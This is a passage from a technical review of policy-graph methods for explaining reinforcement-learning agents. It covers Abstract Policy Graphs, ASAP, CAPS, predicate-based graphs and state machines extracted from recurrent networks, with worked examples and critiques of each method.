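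The running time is at most proportional to |F|²n, where |F| is the number of features and n the number of transitions. Splitting a group on a feature fixes that feature in both halves, so each transition can go through at most |F| splits. After each split, the algorithm updates the importance of up to |F| features, which gives at most |F|² operations per transition. With 15 features and 8,192 transitions, that is about 1.8 million operations, which is trivial for a computer. The size of the graph has no similar limit, because in the worst case the number of splits can double with each extra feature.

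### Tests in an invented factory

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm in PrereqWorld, a manufacturing task they invented. Each binary feature records whether the agent has a particular item, and each action is an attempt to make one item. Making an item may require others and usually uses them up. In a small example, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and item 3 requires item 4. An agent that starts with nothing has to make item 4, turn it into item 3, make item 4 again and then make item 1. The agent loses one point at every step except the last, so a state's value depends only on the expected number of steps left.

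In one experiment, Topin and Veloso tested whether the graph identifies the features that matter in a given state. They generated 100 tasks, each with 15 items and 32,768 states, and built graphs from only some of the non-terminal states. For 1,000 states per task, they compared the features the graphs marked as important with a separately calculated ground truth. The graphs classified over 93 per cent of features correctly when built from 10 per cent of the states, and 98.7 per cent when built from 80 per cent. Topin and Veloso believe the remaining errors come from the order of the splits, because the algorithm takes the best split available at each step and never reconsiders it.

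These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If only two of the 15 features matter in a typical state, labelling every feature unimportant would be correct 87 per cent of the time. The algorithm would still have done better, but by less than one might assume from the raw percentages.

Another experiment measured the size of the graph in tasks ranging from 5 items (32 states) to 30 items (1,073,741,824 states). Because the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, Topin and Veloso infer that graph size depends more on how many actions a task takes than on how many states it has. Their choice of tasks favours this result, because they kept only those that take about twice as many actions as there are items. A 30-item task therefore takes about 60 actions, despite having over a billion states. A task in which most combinations of features call for different treatment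 would produce a much larger graph.

For each graph in this experiment, the algorithm received half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million for 30 items. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a readable graph can summarise a policy over a huge number of states, but not that a few rollouts are enough to build one.

The policies and values in all the experiments came from value iteration, not from neural networks. Value iteration repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of its possible successors until the values stop changing. This produces an optimal policy with accurate values. A neural network's value estimates contain errors, and if these errors vary with a feature, the algorithm may split on that feature unnecessarily or miss a split it should have made. Topin and Veloso designed the method to accept a network's estimates,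 but these experiments did not test how well it works with them.

### When two features matter only together

The algorithm looks at one feature at a time. A simple counterexample shows that, contrary to Topin and Veloso's argument, a group can mix two kinds of states that the agent treats differently without any feature having high importance.

Suppose a lander's description includes one binary feature for whether it is left of the pad and another for whether it is moving left. The lander is moving away from the pad when the two features agree and towards it when they differ. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally common and that the agent leaves its engines off in each.

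| Left of the pad | Moving left | Direction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Away from the pad | −5 |
| Yes | No | Towards the pad | −1 |
| No | Yes | Towards the pad | −1 |
| No | No | Away from the pad | −5 |

The average value is −3 for states left of the pad and for states right of it, and also for moving left and for moving right. Each feature therefore has an importance of zero, and the algorithm never splits the group, however low the threshold, even though changing either feature alone always changes the value by 4.

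The problem can occur even when the features are not perfectly balanced. If the two features are independent and each is true with probability p, the magnitude of each feature's importance is 4 × |2p − 1| × √(p(1 − p)). This peaks at exactly 1, when p is about 0.15 or 0.85, so it never exceeds Topin and Veloso's threshold. The algorithm can find the split only if the features are correlated or one feature's probability of being true is further from 0.5 than the other's.

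Splitting states by action first prevents many such mistakes. A competent agent would probably fire a side engine when moving away from the pad and do nothing when moving towards it, so the two kinds of states would start in different groups. They can still end up in the same group if the agent acts the same way in both, as it would if it had never learned to correct its drift. The graph can therefore hide the kind of mistake an analyst is looking for.

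The PrereqWorld experiments could not have revealed this flaw. In that task, an extra item never makes the final product harder to reach, because the agent can ignore it. Under an optimal policy, a feature can therefore only raise the value or leave it unchanged. The counterexample requires a feature that raises the value in some states and lowers it in others.

One repair is to add a feature for moving away from the pad, which would have an importance of 2 in this group, but the analyst has to think of it first. Another is to check how widely the values vary within each group. *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that helps an agent learn faster by starting with a few coarse abstract states and splitting one when the values inside it have a large spread. The same check would work on a policy graph. In the lander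 group, the values have a standard deviation of 2 even though neither feature has any importance. Splitting the group on either feature would expose the problem, because the other feature would have an importance of magnitude 2 in both halves.

### Grouping by the features behind an action

Two later methods keep the emphasis on the agent's actions but drop expected reward from the grouping. In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) object that people have no intuitive sense of what a state value means. They also see a risk of circular reasoning when the action helps define the node. Saying that the agent accelerates left because it is in a node of states where it accelerates left explains little. They also criticise Abstract Policy Graphs for requiring binary features and for having nodes without a clear meaning. The last point is only partly fair, since each node comes with a list of feature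 values, although a long list can be hard to interpret.

ASAP groups states by which features affect the agent's choice. It calls the groups hyperstates and gives each an attention map, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that show how much each feature matters there. The policy stays fixed while two small functions learn the groups and the maps together. For a state s, a neural network calculates the probability u that s belongs to each hyperstate, and a second function turns these probabilities into an attention map g. The method then uses the map to mask the state:

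ŝ = g × s + (1 − g) × s_baseline

Each feature is multiplied separately. The baseline is a reference state in which the features are treated as absent. Bekkemoen and Langseth use the state at the start of an episode. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the baseline has a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0. If the car is at −0.9 with a velocity of 0.03, an attention map of (0, 1) replaces the position with the baseline value and keeps the velocity, so the masked state is (−0.5, 0.03). If the policy chooses the same action in both states, its choice did not depend on the difference in position.

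Training minimises the sum of three terms over the recorded states:

L = Σ [ ‖π(·|s) − π(·|ŝ)‖² + λ₁ KL(p ‖ u) + λ₂ ‖g‖₁ ]

The squared difference keeps the policy's action probabilities the same after masking. The last term pushes attention towards zero, so a feature keeps its weight only if hiding it would change the agent's behaviour. The middle term measures the gap between the membership probabilities u and a sharper version of them, p. For two equally large hyperstates, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have targets of about 0.69 and 0.31, so training gradually commits each state to one hyperstate. The targets also correct for size, which stops one hyperstate from absorbing every state. After training, the analyst counts transitions between hyperstates to obtain a Markov chain, as in other policy graphs.

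In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes, ASAP produced 11 hyperstates. The agent mainly flapped in two of them. In one, it relied mostly on the position of the nearest pipe and also on its own rotation, but not on its vertical velocity. In the other, it was climbing towards the second pipe but seemed to use the first pipe to judge its position. An Abstract Policy Graph could show that the agent flaps in these situations and what reward it can expect, but the graph's importance measure identifies features that affect the value, not the choice to flap.

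To test the hyperstates, Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned one action to each and let these assignments play in place of the policy. They did the same with k-means clusters based on other descriptions of the states. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes, where higher is better:

| What played | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −114 | 500 | −73 | 480 | 306 |
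| ASAP hyperstates | −133 | 500 | −96 | 458 | 338 |
| Clusters of activations | −114 | 201 | −89 | 2 | 310 |
| Clusters of state features | −200 | 44 | −500 | 2 | 51 |
| Clusters of state values | −200 | 9 | −500 | 2 | 14 |

Value alone was the worst predictor of actions, or tied for worst, in every environment. This is unsurprising, because a car on the left slope and one on the right may be equally far from success but need opposite actions. The table is not evidence against Abstract Policy Graphs, which separate states by action before using value. ASAP did much better than activations in Cart Pole and Flappy Bird and slightly worse in Mountain Car and Acrobot. It had an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to preserve the policy's action probabilities and because the researchers chose the number of hyperstates by inspecting the results of several runs. The Swimmer score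 is higher than the original policy's, so a similar or better score does not mean that the hyperstates reproduce the agent's behaviour.

ASAP does not guarantee one action per node. A car moving left and a car moving right may both have attention maps of (0, 1), because only velocity matters in either case, yet the agent may accelerate in opposite directions. The loss function does not require these states to be in different nodes. Bekkemoen and Langseth found that each hyperstate often matches one action if there are enough hyperstates, but the user has to find that number by trial and error.

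A different baseline could also produce different attention maps and therefore different groups. In Mountain Car, one hyperstate has zero attention on both position and velocity, which means only that the agent acts there as it would at the start of an episode, not that it ignores them. The method also requires access to the policy's gradients and action probabilities, and Bekkemoen and Langseth limit it to states described by a small number of meaningful features. Within those limits, it handles continuous features and stochastic policies, which APG Gen cannot use directly.

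### Training an agent that is easier to group

*ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract; Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent as well as the graph. It groups similar states before the agent learns from them, then clusters the groups after training so that all the states in a cluster lead to the same action. The researchers had observed that graphs with larger clusters tended to have higher fidelity. But enlarging clusters without regard to the action would eventually lower fidelity, since a single cluster containing every state could predict only one action. Training on groups of states makes larger clusters possible, and requiring one action per cluster avoids this problem.

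*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, Min Zhang, shows one way to do this kind of training. It divides the range of each state variable into intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes. In its Mountain Car example, one box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. When the car is at position 0.19 with a velocity of 0.01, the network receives the four endpoints of these intervals instead of the two exact numbers. It therefore chooses the same action everywhere in the box, including in states that no rollout has visited. The car's next state still depends on its exact position and velocity, as well as the action.

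A graph of the boxes alone would have too many nodes to read. When Jin and colleagues checked whether their Mountain Car agent would always reach its goal, their program had to go through about 1.3 million boxes. The second round of abstraction in ATA combines such small groups into clusters that a person can follow.

The size of the boxes is a compromise. Jin and colleagues trained agents with fine, intermediate and coarse boxes. All three sizes worked about equally well in a pendulum-balancing task, but finer boxes gave better results in Mountain Car and Cart Pole. With the finest boxes, the agents eventually performed as well as agents trained on exact states. A lander with coarse boxes might have to choose the same action whether it is about to touch the ground or still has time to slow down, so a method meant to make the agent easier to explain could itself cause a failure.

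Peng and colleagues report competitive rewards and higher fidelity than earlier methods. However, an analyst cannot use the full method on an agent that someone else has already trained, which is also a limitation of Zhang and colleagues' clustering module. The states in a cluster all lead to the same action but can lead to different outcomes, so an analyst looking for failures still has to check how much the expected reward varies within each cluster.

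## The case for grouping states by features people can name

People have to read policy graphs, so on this view each node should be defined by a description they can check, such as "the lander is tilted and near the ground", even if the network does not group states that way. An engineer can then judge whether the agent's action there makes sense and recreate the situation in the simulator. If a node is instead a cluster of activations, the engineer must first work out what its states have in common. Named nodes also mean the same thing for every agent, so an engineer can compare two agents with different networks, or an agent with a human player.

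The idea comes from robotics. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced algorithms that describe a robot's policy in words and answer questions about it, so that non-experts can diagnose faults. For example, a robot might report that it moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. Later researchers have used such conditions, called predicates, in different ways. McCalmon and colleagues' method, CAPS, only labels its clusters with them, while a group in Barcelona makes each combination of predicates a node.

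### How CAPS forms its nodes

McCalmon and colleagues record fewer than 500 time steps. A good Mountain Car agent takes a little over 100 steps per episode, so this covers only four or five episodes. For each step they store the state, the action, the value estimate, the next state and the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy is zero when the policy always chooses the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

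The clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly over the range of the data and trains a decision tree to separate the recorded points from the artificial ones. The tree splits the range into boxes one feature at a time, for example at a position of −0.8 and then at a velocity of 0. A box where recorded points are dense becomes a cluster. Pruning the tree nearer its root merges neighbouring boxes. The clustering also uses the action and the value estimate, because these can differ between similar states.

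McCalmon and colleagues choose the cut with the lowest score:

score = (1/|C|) Σ (V(c) − V̂(c))² + (1/|C|) Σ H(c) + α|C|

Here |C| is the number of clusters, V(c) is the average value estimate in cluster c, H(c) is the entropy of the actions taken there, and α is the penalty per node. V̂(c) is the value that the arrows predict, with every time step counted:

V̂(c) = γ Σ p(c, c′) V(c′)

Suppose one cut gives 5 clusters with a value error of 2.0 and an average entropy of 0.9, while another gives 9 clusters with a value error of 0.8 and an average entropy of 0.5. If α is 0.1, the scores are 3.4 and 2.2, and the larger graph is chosen because its score is lower. Raising α to 0.5 changes the scores to 5.4 and 5.8, so the smaller graph is better.

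The score has two weaknesses. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the value error by 100 but doesn't change the other terms, so the search may choose a different graph for the same policy. The formula for V̂(c) also omits the reward the agent earns in c. If that reward averages −10 per step, a graph with exact transition probabilities still gets a value error of 100 for c.

A CAPS cluster can contain several actions, so McCalmon and colleagues label the arrows with each action and its probability. They also average the policy's entropy over each cluster and mark the 10 per cent of clusters with the lowest averages as critical, on the theory that entropy is lowest where the choice of action matters. For a DQN, which outputs no probabilities, they use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values instead. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the method will mark clusters as critical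 even in a task where no choice matters much.

Liu and colleagues label each node of a CAPS graph with a failure probability and an expected number of steps to the goal. In their Mountain Car graph, one node covers states where the agent is high on the left slope and moving left slowly. The agent never accelerates in these states, and it has an expected 47 steps to go and a failure probability of zero. The failure probabilities come from a separate neural network trained on about 100,000 samples, far more data than the graph is built from.

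### Deriving a label

CAPS labels a node by checking every predicate in every state of the node. Suppose a node contains 20 lander states:

| | Falling fast | Falling slowly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Upright | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The label includes each predicate that holds in more than a fraction β of the states. With β = 0.3, "tilted" (0.80) and "falling fast" (0.75) qualify, while "falling slowly" (0.25) and "upright" (0.20) do not.

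The algorithm then chooses between "and" and "or". The user has already sorted the predicates into groups whose members cannot be true together, such as "falling fast" and "falling slowly", and the algorithm joins members of the same group with "or". For predicates from different groups, it calculates the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, and uses "and" if the result exceeds a threshold δ. Both predicates hold in 14 of the 20 states, so the correlation is

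(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.75) / (0.40 × 0.433) = 0.58

With δ = 0.5, the label is "the lander is tilted and falling fast".

Correlation is a poor guide to this choice because it does not measure how often two predicates are true together. Suppose another node has 20 states, of which 16 are both tilted and falling fast, two are only tilted and two are only falling fast. The combination holds in 80 per cent of states instead of 70, but the correlation is −0.11, so the algorithm outputs "tilted or falling fast". If all 20 states are tilted and falling fast, the formula divides zero by zero, and a programmer has to add a separate rule even though this is the clearest case for "and".

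Hayes and Shah's rule is stricter. As McCalmon and colleagues describe it, a predicate appears only if it holds in every state, so the node in the table would get no label. McCalmon and colleagues found such a node in Cart Pole, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. Their own label described the pole as upright and the cart as moving left or right, on the left or in the middle. The part about movement is almost uninformative because the cart is rarely still. CAPS labels contain more detail than Hayes and Shah's but, unlike theirs, have exceptions. An analyst looking for failures needs to see those exceptions, but if 10 per cent of the states in a node are about to end in a crash, a label with β = 0.3 may leave out the feature that distinguishes them.

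A poor choice of predicates cannot damage the structure of a CAPS graph, because CAPS forms the clusters before it labels them. Two nodes with the same label but very different arrows suggest that the user has left out a predicate that matters.

### Predicates as nodes

In the Barcelona group's graphs, states belong to the same node if the same predicates are true of them. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) starts with ten predicates for Cart Pole, whose state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rotational velocity. If the cart is at 0.5 and moving left, and the pole leans right but is rotating back to the left, three predicates are true: the pole is stabilising on the right, the cart is moving left, and the cart is near the middle.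 The node is the same whether the pole leans by 2 degrees or by 11, although the episode ends at 12.

Climent and colleagues recorded 2,000 runs of each agent. They counted every time step and gave each action its own arrow, even when two actions led to the same node. The number on an arrow is therefore the share of all steps starting at the first node in which the agent takes that action and arrives at the second.

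Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, applied the method to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. They describe a state by what each cook is holding, the state of the pot, the direction of the partner, and six entries for the positions of objects. Each position entry gives the first move on the quickest route to the object, such as "left" for the pot. These entries make the agent's aims easier to read, because an agent that keeps moving in the direction given for the pot is probably heading there.

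These descriptions allow 37,324,800 combinations. The researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, so the graph can contain at most 600,000 of those combinations. When the agent meets a combination that is not in the graph, the researchers use a node that differs from it in one entry, if there is one.

They also built a simpler version of each graph that keeps only the most frequent action in each node. This version is easier to read, but it would omit a mistake that the agent makes one time in ten. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and Vázquez-Salceda released the general method as a Python library, pgeon.

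### Asking the graph questions

The Barcelona group adapted three questions from Hayes and Shah. "What will you do when X?" asks for the agent's actions in all the nodes that match a description X. The answer is an average of the action probabilities in those nodes, weighted by how often the agent visits each one:

P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) P(s) / Σ P(s)

For a cook in Overcooked who is holding soup and facing the serving counter while the pot waits for ingredients, the algorithm gave a 94 per cent probability of interacting with the counter. If no recorded node matches X or comes close, the algorithm returns equal probabilities for all actions, which a reader could mistake for indecision by the agent. Weighting by visits can also hide rare behaviour. If X covers one node with 990 visits and another with 10, the agent's behaviour in the second will barely affect the result, even if it is disastrous.

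The query "When do you do Y?" returns every node where Y is the most frequent action. For the interact action in Overcooked, this list had 159 entries. Hayes and Shah shorten such lists with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas. If the agent brakes both when it is "fast and tilted" and when it is "fast and not tilted", the algorithm reduces the two conditions to "fast". Liu and colleagues dropped the algorithm from CAPS because its running time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

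To answer "why did you not do Y in X?", the algorithm looks for nearby nodes where Y is the most frequent action and lists how their predicates differ from those of X. Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked why a cook carrying a dish went left instead of up. In the nearest node where the cook goes up, the soup was up instead of left, and the directions to the pot and the serving counter also differed. A reader can guess that the cook was heading for the soup, but the graph does not show which of the three differences mattered. The researchers concede that the output is arguably not an explanation in itself.

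Liu and colleagues answer "why not" questions by forcing the agent to take a different action in a critical node, letting the policy continue from there, and reporting the number of steps and the failure probability. This experiment shows what the other action would have led to, whereas comparing nodes suggests what would have made the agent choose it. The experiment requires a simulator, but the comparison needs only recorded behaviour. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng answer similar questions about teams of agents without central control.

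### From actions to intentions

These answers describe single actions, but people usually explain behaviour by its purpose. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) let the analyst propose "desires". Each desire is a set of nodes and an action to take there, such as interacting with the serving counter while holding soup. For every node, they calculate the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil the desire, and if it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, they attribute an intention to the agent. The calculation is essentially the one for finding the chance of an eventual crash, so it also relies on the Markov assumption.

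A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour but produces more false claims. With a threshold of 0.5, one trained cook had an intention 77 per cent of the time and an average probability of 91 per cent of fulfilling it. The latter figure comes from the graph's own transition probabilities, so it is not an independent test of the graph. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15 per cent of the time.

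To answer "why did you do Y?", Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues check whether Y raises the probability of fulfilling a desire. This check fails in nodes where the agent always takes the same action. Before the final step, the probability in a node is a weighted average of the probabilities in the nodes that follow, so the only action taken there raises it by exactly zero on average, however sensible the action is. The researchers also report the chance that the probability does not fall. This can still be high in such a node, but it shows only that the action does no harm.

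### Causes without a predicate

A graph whose nodes are combinations of predicates puts two states in the same node whenever all their predicates match. If the agent acts differently in those states because of something the predicates don't capture, it will seem to choose at random, and none of the questions asked of the graph can reveal the cause.

Climent and colleagues ran into this problem with their ten predicates for Cart Pole. When they used the graph as a policy, taking the most frequent action in each node, the pole often fell or the cart left the track. They concluded that the predicates could not express a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving with it. After they added two "stuck" predicates, one for each side, the graph-based policy performed about as well as the original agent. They warn that having people check the explanations might not be enough to find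 such gaps.

The printed definitions of these predicates cannot explain the improvement. A pole is "stuck" if it is not upright and is neither falling nor stabilising. But a leaning pole counts as falling if it rotates one way and as stabilising if it rotates the other, so it is "stuck" only when its rotational velocity is exactly zero, which almost never happens. The code probably used different cut-offs. How easily readers can check a named node depends on its definition, and those who rely on the name alone may misunderstand it.

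Defenders of named features reply that an analyst can add predicates and measure what was lost without them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for a cook trained to work with an imitation of a human player. A counter separates the two cooks, and one has to pass onions and dishes across it. The pair's average reward was 107.99. The table shows how much of that reward was lost when a graph replaced the trained cook, and the average entropy of the cook's actions in each node.

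| Information about the partner | Action entropy (bits) | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 107.99 |
| What the partner is holding | 1.57 | 107.99 |
| Where the partner is | 1.65 | None |
| Both | 1.49 | None |

The paper's formula and table use opposite signs, but the table makes sense only if its negative figures mean lost reward. Without the partner's position, the policy graph earned no reward. The result also shows that choosing predicates by how much they reduce entropy can fail. Adding what the partner is holding reduced entropy more than adding the partner's position, but only the position restored the reward.

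Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an invented traffic light to explain how this can happen. The light is yellow 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it chooses at random between left, right and down. A graph that separates green from the other colours captures everything that affects the reward, but its average action entropy is 1.15 bits. One that separates red and merges yellow with green has a lower entropy, 0.95 bits, but it cannot show when the agent should go up. This happens because the entropy measure gives harmless variation on red as much weight as uncertainty about when to go up. The paper prints lower entropy figures than these, but ranks the two graphs in the same order.

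Measuring lost reward avoids this mistake, but it requires a simulator and can miss a cause that affects only one episode in a thousand. It also shows that something is missing, but not what it is. To find out, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot the agent's intentions over an episode and look for stretches the graph cannot explain. In one episode, such a stretch ran from about step 200 to step 280, when the cook was stuck because its partner was not passing a plate across the counter.

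Each new predicate also makes the graph larger. Adding what the partner is holding (five possible values) and the partner's direction (eight) multiplies the number of possible nodes by 40 and leaves fewer observations for each.

### Splitting a node with one predicate

Suppose an analyst has recorded 100 visits to the node "near the ground and upright" in 100 different lander episodes, 10 of which end in a crash. The agent fires its main engine every time, and the graph has no predicate for sideways speed. If someone asks why it did not fire a side engine, the answer can mention only height or tilt. The analyst tries two new predicates:

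| Node | Visits | Crashes | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ground and upright | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Same, drifting fast | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Same, not drifting fast | 88 | 1 | 1% |
| Same, left of the pad | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Same, not left of the pad | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Splitting the node by "drifting fast" produces one node that mostly fails and one that is almost safe, while splitting it by "left of the pad" only makes the graph larger. The average entropy of the outcome (crash or landing) falls from 0.47 bits to 0.18 after the split by drift, but stays at 0.47 after the split by position. Unlike the action entropy in the traffic-light example, this measure depends directly on success and failure.

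The 75 per cent figure comes from only 12 visits, so its standard error is about 12 percentage points. An analyst who tries hundreds of predicates on the same 10 crashes will find some that separate them by chance. The analyst therefore needs to check the split on new rollouts, ideally ones that start near the ground with a fast drift.

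## The case for state machines when the agent has memory

The groupings described so far suit agents that choose each action from the current observation alone. An agent with memory can act differently in two situations that look identical. Suppose a robot passes a sign pointing left or right, walks down a plain corridor and comes to a junction, where it must turn the way the sign pointed. In 100 recorded runs, the sign points each way 50 times and the robot always turns correctly. If each node of the graph stands for what the robot currently sees, there is only one junction node, and the robot turns left there half the time. The graph would show the same action probabilities for a robot that turned at random. Following the graph as a policy would send the robot the right way in only half the runs.

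An analyst who knows that the sign matters can add it to the description of the junction. When nobody knows what the agent keeps in memory, the nodes have to come from the memory itself. The result is a state machine, a finite set of memory states with a rule that gives the next memory state for each observation. In a Moore machine, each memory state also has one action attached. The machine receives an observation, moves to the next memory state and takes the action attached to it:

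| Memory state | Action | Left sign | Right sign | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go forward | Heading left | Heading right | – | – |
| Heading left | Go forward | – | – | Heading left | Turning left |
| Heading right | Go forward | – | – | Heading right | Turning right |
| Turning left | Turn left | – | – | – | – |
| Turning right | Turn right | – | – | – | – |

The dashes mark combinations that never occur in the recorded runs.

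This table describes the agent alone, whereas a policy graph holds for only one environment. An engineer can run the table in place of the original policy, connect it to a model of a different building and calculate how often the agent would fail there.

### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network keeps its memory in a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. These numbers vary continuously, so the same memory almost never occurs twice. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that the numbers often track only a few discrete facts. They turned trained networks into Moore machines in five steps:

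1. Run the network and record its hidden state at each step, along with the features it extracts from the observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for hidden states and one for features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every number in the code has to be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that memory and observations pass through the codes. If this changes the agent's behaviour, train the combined network to match the original action probabilities.
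4. Run the combined network and fill in a table with one row per memory code, one column per observation code and the next memory code in each cell.
5. Minimise the table by merging interchangeable rows, then merge columns with identical entries.

The encoder rounds its outputs to produce the code. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through that step unchanged. Before rounding, the encoder applies the function φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which makes it easier for the network to learn to output 0. A code of 64 such numbers has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong agent used only about 380 of them.

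Koul and colleagues first tested their method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In one family of tasks, the agent has to track which of four modes is active, using the current observation, a count of time steps, or both. The method recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 trials. In the other trial, the machine was right 98 per cent of the time but had 50 memory states instead of 10. The method also produced extra states for a network that had learned to recognise strings with even numbers of 0s and 1s. An 8-number code gave a machine with 115 states and 96 per cent accuracy, while a 16-number code gave the correct 4 states. A large machine may therefore reflect small errors in the codes rather than a complicated memory.

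They then applied the method to six Atari games, with four combinations of code sizes for each:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states before minimising | Memory states after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
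| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In the smallest Pong machine, each observation leads to the same memory state regardless of the previous memory state, so the researchers concluded that the agent does not need memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have a single observation symbol, so the agent's actions depend only on the time step. In Freeway, the agent goes up at every step.

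Scores in Breakout and Space Invaders fell substantially. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine did not press it and ran out of time. Koul and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction of rare moments. An analyst searching this machine for weaknesses would find a failure that the original agent does not have.

### What the small machines had seemed to show

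Two of the same researchers soon questioned what people could learn from the minimised machines. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that a single state often combined game screens in which a person would see little in common.

The robot's table shows how this can happen. The 1959 minimising algorithm can fill gaps in a table in any way that lets it merge more states. "Start" and "Heading left" have the same action and no filled column in common, so the algorithm can merge them. The smaller machine still makes the correct turn in all 100 recorded runs. But it no longer distinguishes a robot that has seen nothing from one that has seen a left sign, so if someone removed the sign, the machine would turn left even if the real robot would do something else.

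The Atari transition tables seem to consist mostly of gaps. One Pong machine had 383 memory states and 369 observations, so its table had 141,327 cells, yet none of its states had more than one successor. After minimisation it had three states, all of which branched, so the decisions in the small machine came from the minimisation. In Lunar Lander, a machine with 1,389 states scored 204.9, but its minimised version, with 19 states, scored 147. Two machines that behave identically should score about the same, so the minimisation algorithm probably filled some gaps wrongly.

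Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the drawing. A chain of states without branches becomes one arrow labelled with its length, and several arrows between the same two states become one. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five decision points.

To find out what separates two branches, they take an observation from each and divide the difference between the two codes among the pixels. For each number f in the code, before rounding, the pixels' contributions Sᵢ add up to the whole difference:

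Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

In Pong, this pointed to the ball and the tips of the paddles at the only decision point. The ball's starting position differs very slightly between even and odd rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. Without knowing that, someone would naturally conclude that the agent was choosing its shot according to where the ball was.

To test whether such a choice matters, the researchers remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and send the machine down the most frequent branch instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the branch stays out. The table shows the results for the smaller of two code sizes:

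| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Cart Pole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari agents in the study could play just as well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. This changes how to interpret the earlier Pong result. In a game without chance, the screen and the time step largely determine each other, so the same recorded play fits both a policy that uses only the screen and one that uses only the clock. Researchers would have to vary the game to tell which description is right. Because the fixed sequences work just as well, a branch in a state machine is not necessarily a critical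 point, even if the agent demonstrably responds to something on the screen there.

The three control tasks involve chance, and the observations do matter in them. The Cart Pole machine switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's rotational velocity passes a clear threshold. The Lunar Lander machine starts by firing one of three engines, depending mainly on the craft's velocity, but it is far too large to read whole. Danesh and colleagues had similar trouble when they added chance to the Atari games, because different episodes then had few memory states in common. They could not tell whether the discretisation caused this or the networks really store many separate routines.

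### Controllers that an engineer can check

A state machine that is too large to read can still be useful if a computer can check it. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract machines for such checking. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation z that may not reveal the full state. Their controllers have a set of memory nodes and two probability tables. In node n after observation z, δ(a | n, z) gives the probability of taking action a, and η(n′ | n, z) gives the probability of moving to node n′. Because the action depends on the observation as well as the node, these controllers need fewer nodes than Moore machines.

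If the engineer has a complete model of the environment, the pair (s, n) forms a Markov chain:

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a)

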